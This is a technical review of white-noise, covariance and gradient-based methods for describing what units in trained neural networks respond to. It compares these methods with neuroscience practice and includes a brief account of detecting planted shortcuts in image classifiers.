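| Method | Separation |
|---|---|
| Comparing outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Comparing raw weights | 0.15 |
| Weight-based comparison of all outputs | 0.24 |
| Weight-based comparison of the output for 9 | 0.43 |
| Comparing outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Testing with the diamond worked best, but it requires knowing about the diamond. The weight-based comparison detected the change without that knowledge, which is an advantage over any test on ordinary images. The same method separated stages in the training of a two-layer language model more clearly than existing measures did. So far, it has helped little in identifying which parts of a network are responsible for a change.

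*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) applies quadratic features to the activity of existing language models. These features recover a stable subspace of inputs, although the individual components differ. Spike-triggered covariance has the same ambiguity.

Most language models in use do not have bilinear layers. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) reports that the default is still gated layers, which include another nonlinearity and have no exact quadratic form. *Weight-based Decomposition* gives evidence that fine-tuning can make existing models bilinear with little additional data, including TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights. The resulting kernels would describe the fine-tuned model and not necessarily the original.

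### A separate filter for every input

The gradient at a single input is exact even in a deep network that no simple polynomial fits. A network of linear layers and rectifiers is linear in a small region around almost every input, because a small enough change doesn't switch any rectifier on or off. Within that region,

f(x) = w(x)·x + b(x)

where w(x) is the gradient. Researchers who model the retina call this filter the instantaneous receptive field.

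Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) used it in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* to study three-layer networks that predict how retinal cells respond to natural scenes. A model cell's filter changed from moment to moment, depending on which groups of hidden units were driving the cell. Sometimes the filter had the familiar centre and surround, and at other times it was oriented or textured. A single spike-triggered average would have blended these filters.

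To find the groups, Melander and colleagues measured each hidden unit's contribution, which combines how strongly the input drives the unit with how strongly the unit affects the output. They then trained a sparse autoencoder to find sets of units that contribute together. The same procedure works on image classifiers. In the classifier ResNet-50, they computed contributions for 50,000 photographs and found that fewer channels contributed to each decision than were active. Removing the 2% of channels that contributed most to the class "black widow" greatly reduced accuracy for that class and left other classes mostly unaffected. Choosing channels by contribution gave more precise control than choosing by activation. In a vision transformer, contributions again worked better than activations, though removing channels was less effective than in ResNet-50.

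Liu and colleagues divide contributions further, into individual paths. A path is a chain of units, one per layer, from an input pixel to the output. Its contribution is the product of the derivatives along the chain, added up as the input moves in a straight line from a baseline x′, such as a blank image, to x:

contribution = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ (product of derivatives along the path) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at x. The contributions of all paths add up exactly to f(x) − f(x′).

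Examining individual paths can reveal cancellation that a unit's total contribution does not show. In a digit classifier, Liu and colleagues examined a first-layer unit that was active on images of a 3 but contributed almost nothing to the output for 3. Many of its 16,384 paths to the later layers were strong, but the positive and negative ones almost cancelled.

They also applied the method to a model of 36 cells in a mouse retina, where each cell's response travels along 256 paths between cell types. Three of these paths were enough to reproduce one cell's instantaneous receptive field at a firing peak with a correlation of 0.95. However, the model's predictions for that cell had a correlation of only 0.57 with its recorded firing rate, so a filter that is exact for the model may still be wrong for the neuron.

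### Noise around a single image

A physiologist could estimate the same local filter without access to the weights. Suppose we add noise of standard deviation σ to a photograph x₀ and correlate the responses with the noise. Stein's lemma gives

E[f(x₀ + σε) ε] / σ = E[∇f(x₀ + σε)]

where ε is white noise of variance 1. As σ shrinks, the right side approaches the gradient at x₀. For the cubic unit s³ at an input where s = 2, the gradient along k is 12, and noise with σ = 0.1 gives an average of 12.03. Stronger noise averages over a larger neighbourhood, and when x₀ is mid-grey the result is the ordinary first-order Wiener kernel. Local gradients and white-noise kernels are therefore the two ends of one scale.

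Sampling takes much more computation, though. A single backward pass gives a unit's local filter without sampling error. An estimate from a million noisy copies of a 224 by 224 colour photograph is still off by about 21 degrees, even if the unit is perfectly linear around the photograph and we subtract its response to the original.

Some noise can still be useful, because exact gradients of deep networks are often unstable. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) explains that a rectifier either passes a signal or blocks it, so a tiny change in the image can add or remove whole parts of the filter. Averaging over a Gaussian neighbourhood replaces this on-off response with the probability that the rectifier is active, which also appears in Belrose and Rigg's linear fit. Satkiewicz and colleagues approximate the average by softening the on-off response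 during the backward pass, which leaves the network's output unchanged. Their filters scored better than the corresponding gradients in 46 of 60 comparisons on three image classifiers. Adjusting photographs of other things along these filters for ten steps also produced recognizable features of a chosen class, without the priors that activation maximization usually needs.

They also question whether the gradient is the right local filter. They treat each smooth nonlinearity as a factor that scales its input, and they do not differentiate that factor. For example, SiLU multiplies its input z by a number between 0 and 1 that increases with z. At z = −2 this number is 0.12, but the derivative of SiLU is −0.09, so the two methods give filters with opposite signs. Only the gradient correctly predicts the effect of a small change in the image, but multiplying z by the scaling factor gives the unit's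 output itself. For unsmoothed rectifiers such as ReLU, the two filters are identical.

### The price of exactness

A local filter is exact for one input but may be wrong for another. Computing one unit's filters for 50,000 colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels would produce about 7.5 billion numbers without giving a general description of the unit.

Averaging a unit's gradients over inputs can hide the direction it responds to. The energy unit (k·x)² has the gradient 2(k·x)k, which points in opposite directions for x and −x, so the average over white noise is zero. Averaging the outer product of each gradient with itself avoids this cancellation and, for the energy unit, gives 4kkᵀ, which recovers k. But in a deep unit the gradients may point in thousands of different directions, and the relevant subspace can then be almost as large as the input space.

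Other summaries are based on recurring patterns. For one mouse retinal cell, Liu and colleagues found that four combinations of paths, each with its own average receptive field, accounted for 88% of the variance in path contributions over a film clip. In *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) trace the activity at one position in a layer back to the pixels responsible for it. They collect 50,000 such cases per layer, one per image, and group them into concepts that recur across images.

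All these summaries require choosing which inputs to include and how much weight to give each one. Exact derivatives remove the sampling error at each input but don't determine that choice. If a unit's gradient varies across inputs, averaging its exact gradients over photographs can give a different filter than averaging them over white noise.

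## What white-noise analysis has found in trained networks

White-noise analysis requires only a network's outputs, not its weights or gradients. Borji and Lin tried it on trained networks by averaging the noise images that a classifier assigned to each class and by computing spike-triggered averages (STAs) for units inside the network.

### The noise behind each decision

Albert Ahumada introduced classification images to vision research in 1996. An observer looks for a faint signal in noise and chooses between two answers. The experimenter then subtracts the average noise for one answer from the average noise for the other. Psychologists call this difference a classification image. It shows roughly what the observer is looking for, because noise that happens to resemble it makes the matching answer more likely.

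A network can also classify images of pure noise. If y is 1 when the network labels an image as a 3 and 0 otherwise, the average of the noise images labelled 3 is the STA of y. Here the network's decision replaces a unit's response.

Borji and Lin trained a small convolutional network on MNIST until it classified 99.2% of test digits correctly, then gave it a million white-noise images and averaged the ones it assigned to each digit. The averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognize, and 10,000 images were enough for the resemblance to appear. The network labelled most of the noise as 8, perhaps because an 8 shares so much structure with other digits. When they fed the averages back in, the network classified all of them correctly except the one for 8, which it labelled 2.

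They then used the averages as templates, assigning each test digit to the template with which it had the largest dot product. For comparison, they did the same with logistic regression, a simple classifier that computes one weighted sum of the pixels for each digit. Guessing would give 10% accuracy.

| Templates | Test digits classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Noise averages from the convolutional network | 25.8% |
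| Noise averages from logistic regression | 47.6% |
| Mean training image of each digit | 63.1% |
| Weights of logistic regression | 83.8% |

These scores measure agreement with the true labels. The convolutional network gets only 0.8% of test digits wrong, so its templates must agree with its own decisions on 25.0% to 26.6% of test digits. The noise averages contain information about the network but fail to predict about three quarters of its decisions on real digits.

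The averages from logistic regression and two other kinds of network did not look like digits. Borji and Lin suggest that convolutional networks may extract features in the same way as human vision, which would explain why their averages make sense to people. But the unrecognizable averages were better templates. Even allowing for the classifier's own errors, logistic regression's averages agree with its decisions on at least 40% of digits. Whether an average looks like a digit is therefore a poor guide to how well it describes the classifier.

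Logistic regression also shows that noise averages don't isolate the weights for each digit. The classifier compares ten weighted sums, one per digit, so each average mixes one digit's weights with those of the other digits. The weights themselves were much better templates than these averages.

### Noise built from image-like components

On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, the averages of a million noise images did not resemble the classes. Borji and Lin suggest that this is because the objects are less consistently aligned than the digits in MNIST. Used as templates, the averages classified 23.71% of test images correctly. The mean training images classified 28.69% correctly, so a single template per class works badly on this dataset whether it comes from noise or from the training images.

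To reduce the number of trials, Borji and Lin made noise with some of the structure of real images:

1. They described each of the 60,000 MNIST training images as a weighted sum of 960 Gabor wavelets, which are small striped patches of various sizes, positions and orientations.
2. They found 250 combinations of wavelets that captured 96.1% of the variation in those weights.
3. They gave each combination a random strength within the range found in real digits and added the results to make a noise image.

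With a million of these images, template accuracy on MNIST rose from 25.8% to 35.5%. A similar procedure on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy slightly, to 21.67%. Another experiment used noise generated by autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce their input. Their training was stopped early so that the images contained only faint digits. About 100 of these images were enough to produce recognizable averages.

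Structured noise has fewer dimensions to sample, but some of the structure in the averages comes from the noise rather than the network. In the extreme case, if the "noise" consisted of real digits, the average for 3 would nearly match the mean training image of a 3 for any accurate classifier, however it worked internally. Higher template accuracy with structured noise therefore does not show that the templates describe the network better.

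Some answers were still rare with structured noise. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, the network labelled 484,047 of a million structured noise images as bags, 203 as sneakers and three as sandals. The sampling error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of images, so the error was about 400 times as large for the sandal average as for the bag average.

### The ImageNet trial

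This problem was far worse on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Borji and Lin again used structured noise, this time built from CIFAR-10 photographs, and presented a million noise images to each of several pretrained classifiers. They then used the averages as templates to classify 50,000 validation photographs, where guessing would give 0.1% accuracy.

| Classifier | Template accuracy | Classes never chosen |
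|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 0.180% | 564 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.152% | 539 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.118% | 998 |
| SqueezeNet | 0.104% | 999 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.102% | 999 |
| MNASNet | 0.082% | 922 |
| VGG-19 | 0.074% | 994 |

For ResNet-152, this means 90 correct photographs, where guessing would give about 50. The difference is too large to be luck, but the templates are useless for describing the classifier. Borji and Lin expect more samples to improve the results, but that seems unlikely for SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet. Both networks gave every noise image the same label, and a response that never varies cannot correlate with anything in the input.

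The trial was also a poor test of the method. Borji and Lin used noise images of 32 by 32 pixels to save computation, although the classifiers had been trained on images of 224 by 224. A ResNet shrinks its input 32-fold in each direction, so its last convolutional layer produced a single position instead of the usual 49. They acknowledge that using full-size noise or training the classifiers on small images would be better.

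### Detecting a planted shortcut

Noise averages were more useful for finding a flaw that ordinary tests miss. Borji and Lin added a small x-shaped mark to the top left corner of half the zeros in MNIST, relabelled those images as 1, and trained a network on the altered dataset. The network performed almost perfectly on clean digits but labelled every marked zero as a 1. Its noise averages showed strong activity in the mark's location. The method also located a mark that caused 8s to be labelled as 9s, and another that caused birds in CIFAR-10 to be labelled as cats.

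They compared these averages with the average gradient of the network's error over training images, in which the marks were fainter. The two averages also used different inputs, so the comparison doesn't show that noise reveals more than gradients do. By Stein's lemma, the gradient of a class's score averaged over Gaussian noise equals the correlation between that score and the noise, up to a constant factor. The clearer marks may therefore come from using noise instead of digits as the input.

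The noise averages gave only weak control over the network's decisions. When Borji and Lin mixed 20% of a digit image with 80% of another class's noise average, the network chose that class 21% of the time. Using the class's mean training image instead raised this to 99%, but changed the digit much more visibly.

### Comparing networks with people

Classification images can also be computed for people, so human and network decisions can be compared directly. In *Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces*, Song, Qu and colleagues (2021) added noise to a face midway between the average man and the average woman. Sixteen people each classified 1,000 noisy faces as male or female, and VGG-Face, a network originally trained to identify individuals, classified 20,000. The human and network classification images had a correlation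 of 0.73 and agreed mostly in coarse detail.

Song and colleagues repeated the experiment with AlexNet, a network originally trained to classify objects. After further training, it judged the gender of ordinary faces correctly 89.3% of the time, but its classification image correlated at −0.04 with the human one. They conclude that AlexNet performs the task using completely different information from humans.

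Another of their tests suggests that AlexNet's low correlation with people may reflect a failure of the method as well as a real difference between AlexNet and people. They used each classification image as a template to score 26,902 photographs of faces, then measured the gap between the average scores of female and male faces in standard deviations. The gap was 1.62 for VGG-Face's template, 1.58 for the human one and 0.30 for a scrambled image. For AlexNet's template it was −0.35, about as small as the scrambled image's gap and in the wrong direction. AlexNet itself performs this task well, so a template that fails at it is not a good description of the network.

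A high correlation is not conclusive either, because two systems can match on a simple measure and differ on a detailed one. *Deep networks may capture biological behavior for shallow, but not deep* (Neri, 2022) compares how people and networks detect bars of varying contrast. Some networks reproduced human trends on simple measures, such as the percentage of correct answers, but differed greatly from people on more detailed ones. The networks learned the detailed human pattern when Neri trained them to imitate a model of a human observer, so they had the capacity for it.

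### Filters of individual units

To study single units, Borji and Lin gave each network a million random patterns and averaged them according to each unit's response. They computed filters this way for two layers of the MNIST network and four layers of a CIFAR-10 network. They report that the filters were "exactly the same" as the learned weights, but they show the weights for comparison only for the first layer.

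The theory predicts a match in the first layer, because a first-layer unit is a linear-nonlinear (LN) unit. Each filter in the MNIST network covers only 5 by 5 pixels. With 25 inputs and a million samples, sampling error would leave the STA of a typical rectified unit about 0.3 degrees from the true filter. The match confirms that the procedure works in an easy case, but the network's weights give the same 25 numbers directly.

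The comparison isn't possible in the second layer, because the units' weights apply to the 20 channels of the first layer, while the STA is an image of 14 by 14 pixels. That image is roughly a sum of first-layer filters, each weighted by its connection to the unit and by how often noise activates it. Borji and Lin observe that the second-layer STAs contain structures such as oriented edges and resemble the results of other visualization methods. This shows that the STAs are not just noise, but not how well they predict the units' responses.

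Filters with opposite preferences cancel in such a sum. *Mapping Visual Receptive Fields in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Fu, 2023), a University of Washington master's thesis, gives an example from AlexNet. Two first-layer units prefer edges of opposite contrast, and a second-layer unit adds their rectified outputs. With only these two inputs connected, the second-layer unit responded almost identically to a square and its negative. Its STA under that restriction would be close to zero, although the unit clearly detects edges.

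The filters published for deeper CIFAR-10 layers come from a modified network. Some rectified filters did not respond to noise, so Borji and Lin replaced rectification in the convolutional layers with tanh, an S-shaped function that also passes negative values. This can change what later units compute. If s is the output of an edge filter, the rectified outputs of that filter and its opposite add up to |s|, which responds to edges of either contrast. With tanh, the sum is tanh(s) + tanh(−s), which is always zero. The modified network is therefore better suited to the STA than an ordinary rectified one.

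Borji and Lin also compared the average activity that noise and photographs produced in four layers of the CIFAR-10 network. The averages were very similar in the layer just before the decision but less similar in earlier layers. The noise averages still had some causal influence. When one convolutional layer's average activity for noise labelled "car" was added to its activity for a photograph of a frog, the network classified the frog as a car.

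Neuroscientists also use the STA to inspect models of early vision. *Emergence of sparse coding, balance and decorrelation* mapped the units of a spiking model of visual cortex with 100,000 noise images, and *Temporal prediction captures retinal spiking responses across animal species* mapped a network's units with 200 noise clips of 100 frames each. In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, experimenters showed the same sparse dots to mice and to a digital twin, then used STAs to check the twin's receptive fields. These studies mostly use the STA as an established tool and don't test how faithful it is.

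### Covariance analysis of network units

Borji and Lin left spike-triggered covariance (STC) to future work, but at least three other studies have applied it to trained units. The earliest, *Fundamental principles of cortical computation*, came out three years before their work. Its four example units, from a layer intended to behave like complex cells, each had several excitatory and suppressive filters. One had a dominant filter for horizontal edges, and another had several strong colour filters. The experiment used about 1,700 noise images per input dimension, far more than the 100 spikes per dimension that physiologists recommend.

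Shiraishi and colleagues (2021), in *Reconstructed spatial receptive field structures by reverse correlation technique*, applied the approach to VGG16, a large image classifier. They computed activation-weighted averages and covariances, the equivalents of the STA and STC for graded responses, for every convolutional unit. They also measured each unit's preferred orientation and spatial frequency with striped gratings, and its preferred image categories with photographs. In the third and fourth of VGG16's five blocks, the covariance analysis recovered receptive fields that predicted the units' selectivity.

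This is the most encouraging result for white-noise methods in a standard classifier, because these layers are well beyond those where a single filter should suffice. It is also impressive because a unit at the end of the fourth block receives input from 92 by 92 colour pixels, or 25,392 numbers. However, predicting which orientation or category a unit prefers is easier than predicting its response to each image. A later article on the same network, *Is deep neural networks useful for understanding visual perception?* (2022), found receptive fields similar to those of neurons in visual cortex but concluded that the method has limitations.

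In *Top-down perceptual inference shaping the activity of early visual cortex*, Csikor, Meszéna and colleagues (2025) trained a network without labels on patches of natural images and compared its two main layers with V1 and V2, the first two areas of visual cortex. First-layer units had small striped receptive fields. The STAs of second-layer units had no noticeable structure, but STC and separate tuning curves showed that the units were selective for orientation and wavelength.

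Even STC gave only a partial account of the second layer, "a first glimpse" as Csikor and colleagues call it. When they then presented specially designed images from 15 texture families, a simple decoder could identify the family from second-layer activity 87.6% of the time, compared with 19.4% for the first layer.

### Bars and gratings against reference maps

Physiologists often locate a neuron's receptive field with bars of light before studying it in detail, but they have no independent map to check the result. Fu tested this practice on AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet-18, where such a map can be computed. Fu aimed to find the position and size of each receptive field, not its filter.

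Each unit received 33,984 black or white bars that varied in length, width, orientation and position. Fu kept the bars that produced more than half of the unit's maximum response and added up their outlines, weighting each by the unit's response to it. The result resembles an STA, except that weak responses are left out and black and white bars are counted the same way.

Fu made the reference map for each unit by averaging the size of a modified gradient over the 100 photographic patches that activated the unit most. As a check, Fu covered small squares of the same patches with noise and recorded how much the response changed. The two methods gave nearly identical maps, but both used the same photographs, so their agreement does not show that the maps would hold for other inputs.

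In AlexNet's second layer, the horizontal centres of the excitatory bar maps and reference maps had a correlation of 0.81. The correlation fell quickly in deeper layers. Part of this decline may be a statistical artefact, because most deep receptive fields were near the centre of the input area, so their positions varied little. But the overlap between the maps also declined with depth in AlexNet and VGG16, so the bar maps probably did become less accurate. ResNet-18 showed no clear trend.

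Some errors were large. One third-layer AlexNet unit responded to a magenta spot near the centre of its input, but mapping with the black and white bars put its receptive field well to the right. Using coloured bars corrected this map but did little to improve accuracy overall.

The main problem seems to be that bars activate deep units too weakly. In AlexNet, a unit's best black or white bar usually produced less than half the average response to its ten best photographic patches. No unit responded more strongly to a bar than to its best patch, and many had blank maps because no bar produced a positive response. Fu also tried 113,280 circular grating patches, but these left large overlapping discs in the maps, which made them unusable. The thesis does not test white noise, which would probably activate the deepest units even less than bars because it rarely contains extended edges.

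## Units that low-order methods miss

White-noise analysis can miss a unit even when noise activates it often. The spike-triggered average (STA) and spike-triggered covariance (STC) reduce the activating inputs to a mean and a covariance, which are first- and second-order averages. Researchers disagree about whether these two orders are enough. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a nonlinearity could leave both the mean and the variance unchanged, but point out that most known physiological nonlinearities change at least one of them. This observation about neurons need not hold for trained networks.

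Low-order methods can miss a relevant direction entirely, or find it but misdescribe how the response varies along it. A more flexible N fixes only the second problem.

### A unit with a flat average and a flat covariance

Suppose that a unit has three perpendicular filters of length 1, with outputs s₁, s₂ and s₃. It responds with 1 when the product s₁·s₂·s₃ is positive and with 0 otherwise. The product is positive for four combinations of signs:

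| s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
|---|---|---|
| + | + | + |
| + | − | − |
| − | + | − |
| − | − | + |

Under Gaussian white noise, these combinations are equally likely. Each output is positive in two rows and negative in two, so the STA is zero. Any two outputs have the same sign in two rows and opposite signs in the other two, so their covariance is zero. The size of an output doesn't depend on its sign, so every variance stays at 1. The activating inputs therefore have the same mean and covariance as all the inputs, and neither the STA nor STC can recover the filters, even with unlimited data. Plotting the response against the outputs of two known filters would also give a flat surface at ½, because the third output is equally likely to be positive or negative.

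A third-order average reveals them. The response multiplied by s₁s₂s₃ averages 0.25, and the corresponding Wiener term explains 26% of the variance in the unit's response. But for a 28 by 28 image, the third-order kernel has about 81 million coefficients.

Offsetting one filter output is enough to break the exact cancellation. Suppose the unit responds when (s₁ + 0.5)·s₂·s₃ is positive. Because s₁ + 0.5 is positive for 69% of noise images, s₂ and s₃ tend to have the same sign when the unit responds. STC therefore finds two directions in the plane of their filters, with variances of 1.24 and 0.76. By the rule of thumb for STC, about 13,000 activating inputs would be enough to detect the raised variance at d = 784. STC still misses the filter for s₁, but an analyst can now select the inputs for which s₂·s₃ is positive. Among those, the unit responds whenever s₁ exceeds −0.5, so an STA recovers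 the last filter.

Most network units include a constant offset like this 0.5, so perfectly flat cases are probably rare. However, the white-noise studies of trained networks stopped at second order, so they could not have found one.

### How the lowest order sets the cost

Learning theorists study the same problem under the name of single-index models, in which a response depends on one unknown filter. They expand the response in Hermite polynomials of the filter's output s:

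- order 1: s
- order 2: s² − 1
- order 3: s³ − 3s
- order 4: s⁴ − 6s² + 3

These are Wiener's uncorrelated terms for a single filter and noise of variance 1. The lowest order with a nonzero coefficient determines which average reveals the filter. If that order is 1, the STA reveals it, and if it is 2, the covariance does. If it is 3 or more, both are flat and neither reveals the filter.

*Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why higher orders need more samples. It studies how a two-layer network learns an unknown single-index model. Like the analyst, the network must find a filter from inputs and responses. In d dimensions, a random first guess has an overlap of about 1/√d with the true filter, or 0.036 for a 28 by 28 image. A term of order n pulls the guess towards the filter with a strength proportional to that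 overlap raised to the power n − 1. The pull therefore doesn't depend on the overlap for order 1, but it shrinks to about 0.001 for order 3 and 0.00005 for order 4, while the noise in the estimate doesn't shrink with it.

Ordinary gradient training needs a number of samples that grows as dⁿ⁻¹ for orders above 2. Chen and colleagues give a training procedure that needs only about dⁿᐟ², which matches a lower bound for a broad class of efficient algorithms. Leaving out constant factors, this gives the following numbers at d = 784:

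| Lowest order | Ordinary training | Improved procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 784 | 784 |
| 3 | 615,000 | 22,000 |
| 4 | 482 million | 615,000 |

If the filter covers only k pixels, with k much smaller than √d, the effort required to estimate it grows as kⁿ instead of with d. In a convolutional network, an analyst can get much of this reduction by restricting the noise to the pixels connected to the unit.

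Transforming a unit's response can make its order much lower than that of the raw response, and the lowest order available this way is the one that matters. For example, the unit s³ − 3s has an STA that vanishes at a noise level of 1, but its response exceeds 2 only when s exceeds 2, so a first-order average of just the inputs with responses above 2 recovers the filter. Similarly, a graded unit that outputs the product s₁s₂s₃ has a flat STA and STC, but weighting each input by the absolute value of the response gives a variance of 2 along all three filters. Chen and colleagues report that for any polynomial of one filter's output, some transformation lowers the order to 1 or 2.

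Transforming the response doesn't always help. The unit s²·exp(−s²) responds most when s is 1 or −1, and less on either side of those values. Each response below the maximum can come from either a small or a large value of s². Weighted by how often they occur, these two values of s² average exactly 1, which is the variance of the noise. So no function of the response can make the covariance informative, and the lowest useful order is 4. When Chen and colleagues trained networks on this unit, the number of samples needed grew roughly as d², as the theory predicts. Transforming the response of the original three-way unit doesn't help either, because that response takes only two values.

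In *The Generative Leap*, Damian, Lee and Bruna (2025) extend the theory to several filters. Their algorithm finds the filters in stages, using those already found to look for the next, as in the example with the offset. The hardest stage determines how many samples are needed. The sign of a product of r filter outputs needs about dʳᐟ² samples, or d¹·⁵ for the three-way unit. Polynomials need only a number of samples proportional to d, as do rectified networks that depend on a few directions.

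This is encouraging for research on rectified networks, but the theory has two limits. It treats the number of relevant directions as small and fixed, which may be false for deep units. It also describes only how the resources required grow with d, leaving out constant factors that can be very large, especially for units that rarely respond.

These sample requirements all apply when only inputs and responses are observable. The gradient of s²·exp(−s²) points along the filter at almost every input, so a single backward pass replaces some multiple of 615,000 samples. For the graded product s₁s₂s₃, the gradients at three random inputs span the relevant subspace.

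### The right filter with the wrong response

A rectified unit shows the other kind of failure. Let f(x) = max(0, s − θ), where s is the output of a filter of length 1 and the noise has variance 1. The threshold θ is then in standard deviations of s. The shares of variance that the linear and quadratic Wiener terms explain fall quickly as θ rises:

| Threshold | Responses per million noise images | Linear share | Quadratic share | Error of the STA's direction |
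|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 | 73% | 23% | 2° |
| 1 | 159,000 | 37% | 43% | 3° |
| 2 | 23,000 | 9% | 26% | 5° |
| 3 | 1,350 | 1% | 5% | 16° |
| 5 | 0.3 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | no estimate |

The last column gives the typical error after a million noise images of 28 by 28 pixels.

The first two orders describe a unit with a threshold of 0 almost completely. With a threshold of 2, they leave 65% of the variance unexplained, although the STA is only 5 degrees from the true filter. A low score for a quadratic model is therefore weak evidence that the filter is wrong. The third and fourth orders would explain another 34% and 19% of the variance, but it is easier to bin the responses by the output of the estimated filter, which would show a flat line that starts to rise near 2.

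Binning fails when none of the noise images activate the unit. If the threshold is 5 standard deviations, about one noise image in 3.5 million activates the unit. Increasing the noise contrast fivefold would lower the threshold to one standard deviation, but pixels have a limited range, and a deep unit may have a threshold far higher than 5.

Gradient search has an advantage here because it can increase the sum before rectification, whatever the threshold. The resulting image alone does not show where the threshold lies, but an investigator can find the threshold by presenting the image at increasing contrast and noting where the response begins.

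The search can also provide a starting point for noise analysis. If the investigator adds noise of variance 1 to an image with s = 6, the unit with a threshold of 5 responds to 84% of the noisy images. The STA and STC of the added noise then describe the unit, but only around that image.

### Pooling over shifted filters

Many network units combine copies of the same filter at different positions. For example, a unit might apply a 5 by 5 filter at 10 by 10 positions, square the outputs and add them. This unit can be described with just 25 weights and a pooling rule. But the 100 shifted copies are linearly independent, so the relevant subspace has 100 of the 196 dimensions in the 14 by 14 pixel patch they cover. A complete STC analysis would return 100 eigenvectors, and probably none would look like the filter.

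Two copies are enough to show the blending. Let k₁ and k₂ have length 1 and an overlap k₁·k₂ of 0.8, as neighbouring positions might, and let

f(x) = (k₁·x)² + (k₂·x)²

The eigenvectors point along k₁ + k₂ and k₁ − k₂. The sum is a blurred version of the filter, with a variance of 2.8. The difference between the copies has a variance of only 1.2, so detecting it takes 81 times as much data. A small sample would show only the blurred filter and hide the pooling. With enough data, the difference would also appear, but it doesn't match any part of the unit.

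Max pooling, which passes on only the largest of several outputs, blurs the STA in a similar way. On each input, the gradient is the filter copy with the largest output, so it isn't blurred. But the STA is proportional to the average gradient, which is the average of all the copies, weighted by how often each has the largest output. Bright and dark stripes at different positions can largely cancel in that average.

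### Dividing by local contrast

Other units divide their response by the overall contrast of the input. A simple example is

f(x) = k·x / √(0.1 + ‖x‖²/d)

Although the formula is short, every pixel affects the divisor, so the relevant subspace is the entire input space. White noise hardly tests the division, because random images of the same contrast have nearly equal lengths. At d = 784, ‖x‖²/d is about 1 and varies by only 5%. A linear fit therefore predicts the unit's responses to fresh noise very well. If the contrast doubles, the linear fit predicts doubled responses, but they rise by about 4%.

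The division is easier to detect if it depends on a few filters, because STC can then find them as directions of reduced variance, as it did in a simulation by Schwartz and colleagues. They stress that a second-order Wiener model still cannot describe the response, since no sum or difference of squares reproduces a division. An analyst can describe the response by keeping the filters and fitting N without assuming its form.

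Binning is impractical with many filters, so for their monkey neurons, Rust and colleagues summed the squared outputs of the excitatory filters and, separately, those of the suppressive filters. They then estimated N as a function of these two sums. This is reasonable only if the filters within each group combine as a sum of squares. Plots of pairs of filters supported that assumption for their cells.

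### Filters that seem to change with the stimulus

Auditory researchers have the most experience with linear descriptions of nonlinear neurons. Their usual filter, the spectrotemporal receptive field, assigns a weight to each sound frequency at each moment before the response. *Input-Specific Gain Modulation by Local Sensory Context Shapes Cortical and Thalamic Responses* cites findings that such filters predict less than half of the reliable response variance in primary auditory cortex. Random variation between trials can't explain this shortfall, because reliable variance excludes it. The paper challenges the assumption behind linear filters that a neuron's sensitivity to one part of a sound doesn't depend on the rest of the sound.

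Linear filters may also miss part of what drives these neurons. *Network Receptive Field Modeling Reveals Extensive Integration and Multi-feature Selectivity* fitted small networks to auditory cortical neurons and concluded that the neurons probably combine sound over a wider range of times and frequencies than linear or LN models suggest. The paper proposes that linear filters miss the full range because the neurons combine sounds in a highly nonlinear way.

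A wrong model can also make a neuron appear to change when only the stimulus has changed. In *Differences between Spectro-Temporal Receptive Fields Derived from Artificial and Natural Stimuli*, Laudanski, Edeline and Huetz (2012) recorded the same cortical neurons' responses to animal calls and to artificial sounds called ripples. They matched the two sets of sounds in frequency content, average power and modulation. The calls gave significant filters in 62% of cells and the ripples in 68%. In many cells with significant filters from both, the two filters differed in preferred frequency, timing or shape by more than they would for a simulated linear neuron.

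The best linear filter, like a Wiener kernel, depends on the stimuli as well as the neuron. Christianson, Sahani and Linden showed in *The Consequences of Response Nonlinearities for Interpretation of Spectrotemporal Receptive Fields* (2008) that a neuron with a fixed nonlinear response can have different best linear filters for different kinds of sound. Different filters therefore don't by themselves show that the neuron adapted to each kind.

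A unit with two input pixels shows how far this can go. Let its response be x₁², so that it ignores x₂ completely. Under Gaussian white noise, its STA is zero. Now keep x₁ Gaussian but set

x₂ = (x₁² − 1)/√2

The two pixels are still uncorrelated and each still has a variance of 1, so checking the stimulus covariance would not reveal a problem. But the response now has a covariance of 1.41 with x₂ and zero with x₁, so the STA points entirely along x₂, the pixel that has no effect on the unit's response.

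The weights of an ordinary trained network stay fixed during testing, so adaptation cannot explain why a unit's estimated filter differs between noise and photographs. The difference must come from a nonlinear response or from estimation error. Comparing filters across stimulus ensembles is therefore an easy way to test whether a linear description is adequate.

### Fitting the subunits directly

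One reply to these failures is to put the suspected structure into the model. A subunit model has the form

f(x) ≈ N(Σⱼ wⱼ G(kⱼ·x))

Each subunit applies a filter kⱼ and a nonlinearity G. The model multiplies the results by weights wⱼ, adds them, and passes the sum through N. An analyst chooses the number of subunits and adjusts the filters and weights to minimize prediction error.

Unlike STC, this approach can recover the individual filters as well as the subspace they span. If G squares its input, the filters can be recovered only up to a rotation, but rectification removes this ambiguity. For example, a unit with two perpendicular rectified filters has a response of 1 to an input with s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −1, whereas the same model with both filters rotated by 45 degrees predicts 1.41.

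The result depends on having the right G and the right number of subunits, and the fit can get stuck in a local optimum. *Estimating receptive fields of simple and complex cells in early visual cortex* (Nguyen, Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier versions. A model by Vintch and colleagues slides two filters across the image, but fitting it apparently required carefully chosen starting values and alternating between parts of the model. The nonlinear input model of McFarland and colleagues lets each subunit have its own filter. It can describe more kinds of neuron, but it has many more parameters.

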